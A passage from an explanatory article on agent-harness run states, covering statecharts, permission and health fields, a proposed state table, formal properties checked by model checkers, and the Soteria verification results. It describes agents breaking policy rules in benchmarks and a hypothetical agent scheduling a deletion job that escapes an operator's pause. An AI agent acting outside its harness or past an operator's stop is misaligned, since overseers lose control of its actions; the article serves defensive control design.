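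New states are also hard to add later. Kubernetes is a system that runs programs across many computers, and its *api changes* counts a change to its interface as compatible only if existing fields and values keep their meaning. Suppose "working" has always included waiting for a rate limit, and a new version reports those waits as "suspended". An older console that restarts every run not listed as "working" will restart runs that only needed to wait.

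Designers can also keep the set small by reusing an existing state for a new purpose. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), a case study on nuclear regulation, reuses A2A's AUTH_REQUIRED for the point where a person must cryptographically sign a binding action. Routine checks never enter that state. However, a general-purpose A2A client might interpret the wait for a signature as an expired login.

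The main argument for more states is that a state's name can show the cause and the remedy. *LAP* (2026), a protocol for agents that operate laboratory instruments, adds three states to A2A's eight: "safety-hold" when a hazardous task lacks a valid operator token, "paused-fault" when a hardware interlock trips, and "sample-wait" when a sample hasn't arrived. With too few states, an operator may investigate the agent when the problem is elsewhere. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) describes a deployed agent-governance system whose interface may still show "running" after the agent's own software has reported the task completed, because the service is waiting for the result file.

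A harness can store detailed states for its own operators and translate them into MCP's five for everyone else, so running and suspended runs both appear as "working". The translation should go only one way, because nobody can recover the detailed state from "working".

### A test for adding a state

Two conditions deserve separate states if they differ in at least one of these:

- what the agent may do
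- who may end the condition
- what an operator should do next

*LAP*'s additions pass. An operator's token ends a safety-hold, a paused-fault may clear by itself, and a delivery ends a sample-wait.

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* adds several task states to A2A's, with mixed results under this test. "Awaiting-approval" is worth separating from "auth-required", because a database administrator who can issue a login may have no right to approve a deletion. "Retrying" probably doesn't need its own state, since the agent may do the same things as in "working" and the operator has nothing to do in either. A retry count next to "working" would be enough.

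Sometimes a flag is better than a separate state. In *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating agents that work for different people, an operation goes from "proposed" to "committed" only when the agent reports having made the change. If the operation is authorized before then, it stays "proposed" and gets a flag, because an authorized change may not have been made yet.

Taken literally, the test would produce a new state for every approver, because different people may end the wait when a run needs Monday's manager rather than Tuesday's. The test works better if it distinguishes only kinds of approver, such as "whoever may issue the grant", and a separate field records the person's name.

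### Statecharts and parallel regions

Even a careful list of states can become unmanageable if it has to cover every combination of conditions. *Statecharts* (Harel, 1987) introduced a diagram that avoids this, using a digital wristwatch as the main example.

A statechart can group states so that one transition applies to the whole group. A watch, for example, is either "dead" or "alive", and removing the battery takes it from any state within "alive" to "dead". An agent's run can similarly have a "live" group, with one "cancel" transition that applies to every state in it.

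A group can also contain *parallel regions*, each with its own current state. The watch's "alive" group has six, including one for the light and one for each alarm, so the design doesn't need a separate "light on" version of every display. Two regions with 1,000 states each would need a million states in a flat list.

For a live run, three regions cover the distinctions in the earlier sections:

- **Activity:** running, pausing, paused, suspended, awaiting information, awaiting reauthorization
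- **Permission:** full, reduced, none
- **Health:** normal, impaired

A flat list would need 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 states, while three fields need only 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 values. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* already separates task state from health. A flat list would need 126 states to cover every combination of its 14 task states and nine health states.

Regions can still depend on each other, because a transition's guard may refer to another region's state. For example, when someone resumes a paused run, it goes to running if its permission is full or reduced, and to awaiting reauthorization if its permission is none. Another guard rules out running with no permission, which removes two of the 36 combinations.

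A statechart can also return to whichever state in a group was last active. When the watch's alarm stops, the watch goes back to its previous display. A resumed run could return to awaiting information if it was in that state when the operator paused it. The permission region shouldn't work this way, because it would restore any permissions that someone had withdrawn during the pause.

A drawback of separate fields is that people may not use them. Kubernetes developers discussed a similar division between an object's "phase" and its "conditions". They seemed to agree that the two should be independent, but one noted that many objects had no conditions and that most fields in existing conditions went unused.

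### Why "degraded" and "paused" belong in different fields

A run can be both paused and degraded, because "paused" describes what the run is doing and "degraded" describes what it is able or allowed to do when it runs.

Suppose the email service fails at 2:05, and the harness blocks all email and sets its only status field to "degraded". At 2:10 the operator pauses the run, so "paused" replaces "degraded". When the operator resumes the run at 2:15, the field changes to "running", which doesn't show that email is still blocked. A harness that sets permissions from this field would unblock email at 2:15, although the service doesn't recover until 2:17.

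With separate fields, the pause changes only the activity, and the permission stays at "reduced". The console can still show "degraded" for any running agent with reduced permission or impaired health.

### A proposed state table for the copying run

No standard defines this set of states, so the table below proposes one based on the rules from the earlier sections. The 2:35 deadline assumes a halt at about batch 32. An earlier halt would need an earlier deadline because more batches would remain.

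| Value | Actions allowed | What causes entry | Who or what may end it | What happens at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity: running | Those the permission value allows | The run starts, or a halt ends | The agent by finishing, or the harness or an operator by halting it | If the credential will expire too soon, the harness warns the operator beforehand |
| Activity: pausing | No new calls, but the current batch may finish | An operator's stop, or a failed check on the work | The harness, once it has stored the checkpoint | After 30 seconds, the harness kills the process, marks the batch unknown and saves that result |
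| Activity: paused | None | The harness has stored the checkpoint | The owner of each stop, or the person responsible for the data after a failed check | At 2:35 the harness releases the lock, and the run stays paused |
| Activity: suspended | None, except the harness's own trial requests | A rate limit, a database outage, or an operator's "hold until email works" | The harness, once the cause has cleared and it knows what happened to the last batch | At 2:35 the harness releases the lock. After too many failed trials, it pauses the run and calls the operator |
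| Activity: awaiting information | None | Two records have the same customer number | The person responsible for the data, by choosing a record | The run leaves out both records and lists them for review |
| Activity: awaiting reauthorization | None | Expired or withdrawn authority, or a deletion that needs approval | Whoever may issue the grant or decide on the deletion | At 2:35 the harness releases the lock. It deletes nothing, and the run stays halted |
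| Permission: full | Read and lock the old database, write to the new one, email customers | A grant from the company | The harness, an operator or the issuer, by reducing it | It falls to "none" when the credential or authority expires |
| Permission: reduced | Only those that every current restriction allows | An email outage, or an operator's restriction | The harness after an outage, or the operator who set the restriction | If no useful work remains, the harness releases the lock and suspends the run |
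| Permission: none | None | Expired or withdrawn authority | Whoever may issue a new grant | The harness must release the lock before a known expiry, or use its own credential afterwards |
| Health: normal | Those the permission value allows | All tools and checks work | The harness, when it detects a fault | No deadline |
| Health: impaired | Those the permission value allows | A tool is down, or an untested model has replaced the usual one | The harness, once the fault has been gone for a set time | The harness calls the operator |
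| Ended: completed, failed or cancelled | None | The copy is finished, can't continue, or someone cancels it | Nobody | No deadline |

### Three properties to check

A table this size can contain mistakes that are hard to spot by reading. It should have at least three properties, which can each be written as a short formula. In the formulas, G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not", → means "implies", and W means "until, if ever".

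1. Every non-terminal state has an exit that doesn't depend on the agent. For every state *s* outside the set of terminal states *T*, some exit *e* has an actor other than the agent: ∀*s* ∉ *T* ∃*e* ∈ exits(*s*): actor(*e*) ≠ agent.
2. After an operator's stop, the run doesn't return to running without a human event: G(stop → (¬running W release)). Here "release" means that everyone with a stop on the run has lifted it.
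3. Permission never rises without a grant. If *p* is the permission level now and *p*′ the level at the next step: G(*p*′ > *p* → grant).

A cooperative pause with no time limit breaks the first property, because only the agent's own code can end "pausing". The 30-second limit in the table fixes this.

The third depends on what counts as a grant. When the email service recovers, the harness raises the permission from "reduced" to "full" without asking anyone. This is acceptable only if the original grant allowed it, for example by stating that email may resume after five successful trials. The agent must not be able to write or edit that statement.

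An exit may exist without anyone using it. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, propose 14 properties for the life of a subtask, and some are stronger than the first one here. One of them is that a subtask can't wait forever for another to finish:

AG(state = AWAITING DEPENDENCY → AF(state ≠ AWAITING DEPENDENCY))

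AG means "always, on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". The proposed table would fail an equivalent rule for paused runs, since an operator may never come back. A company that wants to satisfy the rule needs a final deadline, such as cancelling any run that has been halted for 30 days.

Some guards also need a person's judgement. *StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a harness built around states with checked transitions, separates conditions that software can test from those it can only record as someone's statement. In the copying run, the harness can count 16,000 records, but only the data engineer can state that the cause of the missing 12 is understood. StateM also lets the agent edit permitted parts of its own rules, which shouldn't include the rules for ending a halt.

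### How a model checker tests them

A *model checker* is a program that starts from a system's initial state and follows every permitted transition until it has found every state the system can reach. If a property fails, it prints the sequence of steps that led to the failure.

Suppose the table let any sender resume a paused run, as the harness did when the orchestrator restarted the copying at 2:20. The model checker would report a path that breaks the second property:

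1. An operator's stop takes the run from running to pausing.
2. The harness stores the checkpoint, and the run becomes paused.
3. The orchestrator sends "resume", and the run is running again with no release.

The search is small, covering at most 432 live states. Each of two people may or may not have a stop on the run, which multiplies the 36 combinations by four, and an approval may be absent, open or granted, which multiplies the result by three.

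Designers of agent protocols already use this method. *Anumati* (2026) describes a seven-state lifecycle for one agent's consent to another's policies. The model checker TLC found no violations of the nine properties it checked. The search allowed up to three policy changes, two changes in an agent's capabilities and four recorded events per period of consent, so it doesn't prove anything about longer histories.

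A correct model doesn't guarantee correct software. *BenchShield* (2026), which protects tests of AI agents from cheating, also uses TLC and notes that its checks cover the model, not the actual system or its isolation. Developers therefore have to test the harness too. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) does this by trying to break its own rules, for example by starting a phase before the previous one has ended, and checking that the guard refuses.

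Tests can miss faults that depend on exact timing, so *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends repeating some stop tests 30 times. One stop test of the author's own harness failed once in ten grouped runs, and the author found no cause.

The same formulas can check logs of real runs if the logs show who caused each transition. *ANASSA* (2026), an architecture for agents that work with maps and other spatial data, records the cause, the actor or policy, and the time of every transition.

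### What Soteria verified and measured

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies formal checks to an agent's plans instead of to the states of its run. Before acting, the agent writes a plan as a set of states with guarded transitions. Dafny, a program that proves properties of code, then checks that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the company's policies.

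In one example, an airline's agent plans to look up a reservation, check that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, and cancel it. The policy also requires checking that the customer hasn't already flown, so Soteria rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool, and the agent has to repair it.

The check for getting stuck would also be useful for run states. If a "resume" command has rules for full permission and for no permission, but none for reduced permission, a degraded run can never resume.

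Agents may depart from a verified plan, so Soteria also checks each call as it happens and blocks any that would break a rule. Across 207 tasks and four models, no run with Soteria broke a rule, while the alternatives kept at most 93% of runs free of violations on any benchmark. On average, Soteria completed 1.7 times as many tasks without a violation as the best alternative. With Claude Opus 4.6 on the airline tasks, it completed 88% without a violation, compared with 56%.

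Blocking accounts for the zero violations. With verified plans alone, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations on the airline tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22. The measurement also favors blocking, because He and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that Soteria enforces. The rise in completed tasks is better evidence that the plans help, since an agent with a plan has a next step after a refusal.

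With Soteria, an airline task using GPT-5.4-mini cost about four times as much as it did without guardrails. On a set of harder tasks, Opus completed 18.6% with Soteria and 30.2% without guardrails, although it broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed without them.

Soteria can't check the proposed table directly because it doesn't allow loops in plans, and a run can move between running and paused many times. People also have to confirm that the formal rules match the written policy, which took a few hours for each benchmark.

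### Three hard cases

An operator can stop a run while it is awaiting reauthorization. Suppose an agent asks at 2:10 to delete 12 records, the operator stops the run at 2:12, and a manager who hasn't noticed the stop clicks "Allow" at 2:14. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists this late click as one way an action can run after a stop. Under its rules, a stop withdraws every open approval request, so the manager's click has no effect.

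*MPAC* instead freezes pending operations when it suspends the work they belong to. Freezing a request saves the agent from asking again, but withdrawing it is safer because the operator may have stopped the run because of this deletion. The harness should tell the agent that a stop withdrew the request, not that someone refused it, so that the agent can ask again after the stop is released.

At 3:00 the copying run's credential expires while the run is paused. Its permission changes from "full" to "none", but its activity remains "paused". Because these are separate fields, a new credential at 3:30 restores the permission and the run stays paused. If a single field held both, the new credential would restart the run despite the operator's stop.

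**An approval arrives for a cancelled run.** The operator cancels the run at 2:20, and the manager approves the deletion at 2:25. Cancelled is a terminal state, so the approval can't change anything. *MPAC* automatically rejects pending operations when someone withdraws the work they belong to. The harness should also tell the manager that the run had already ended, or the manager may believe the records were deleted.

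A restart can accidentally undo a cancellation. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns that a marker meant for crash recovery may remain after a deliberate stop, so that the next restart continues the work. The harness should check whether a run is in a terminal state before recovering it.

### Actions outside the harness

These rules apply only to actions that pass through the harness. Suppose that at 2:05 the agent schedules a job in the old database to delete duplicate records at 4:00. The operator pauses the run at 2:16, but the job still deletes the records at 4:00, even though the harness's log satisfies all three properties.

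A harness may not even control the commands it starts itself. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* tested this by interrupting a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three trials the command kept running and finished its work.

This limit is a reason to reduce the ways an agent can bypass the harness. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness in which the model only proposes actions and the host program authorizes them, though the paper claims no formal guarantee of safety. For the copying run, the company can withhold permission to create scheduled jobs, confine commands to a sandbox with no network access of its own, and use credentials that the databases check on every request.

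If the agent needs to start work elsewhere, the harness should record how to stop that work before allowing it to start. The status line can then read "Paused. One scheduled job will still run at 4:00." The model may also be able to list outside work that the harness missed. During a pause, the harness can prompt it for that list without giving it any tools, and the operator can check the list against the databases.
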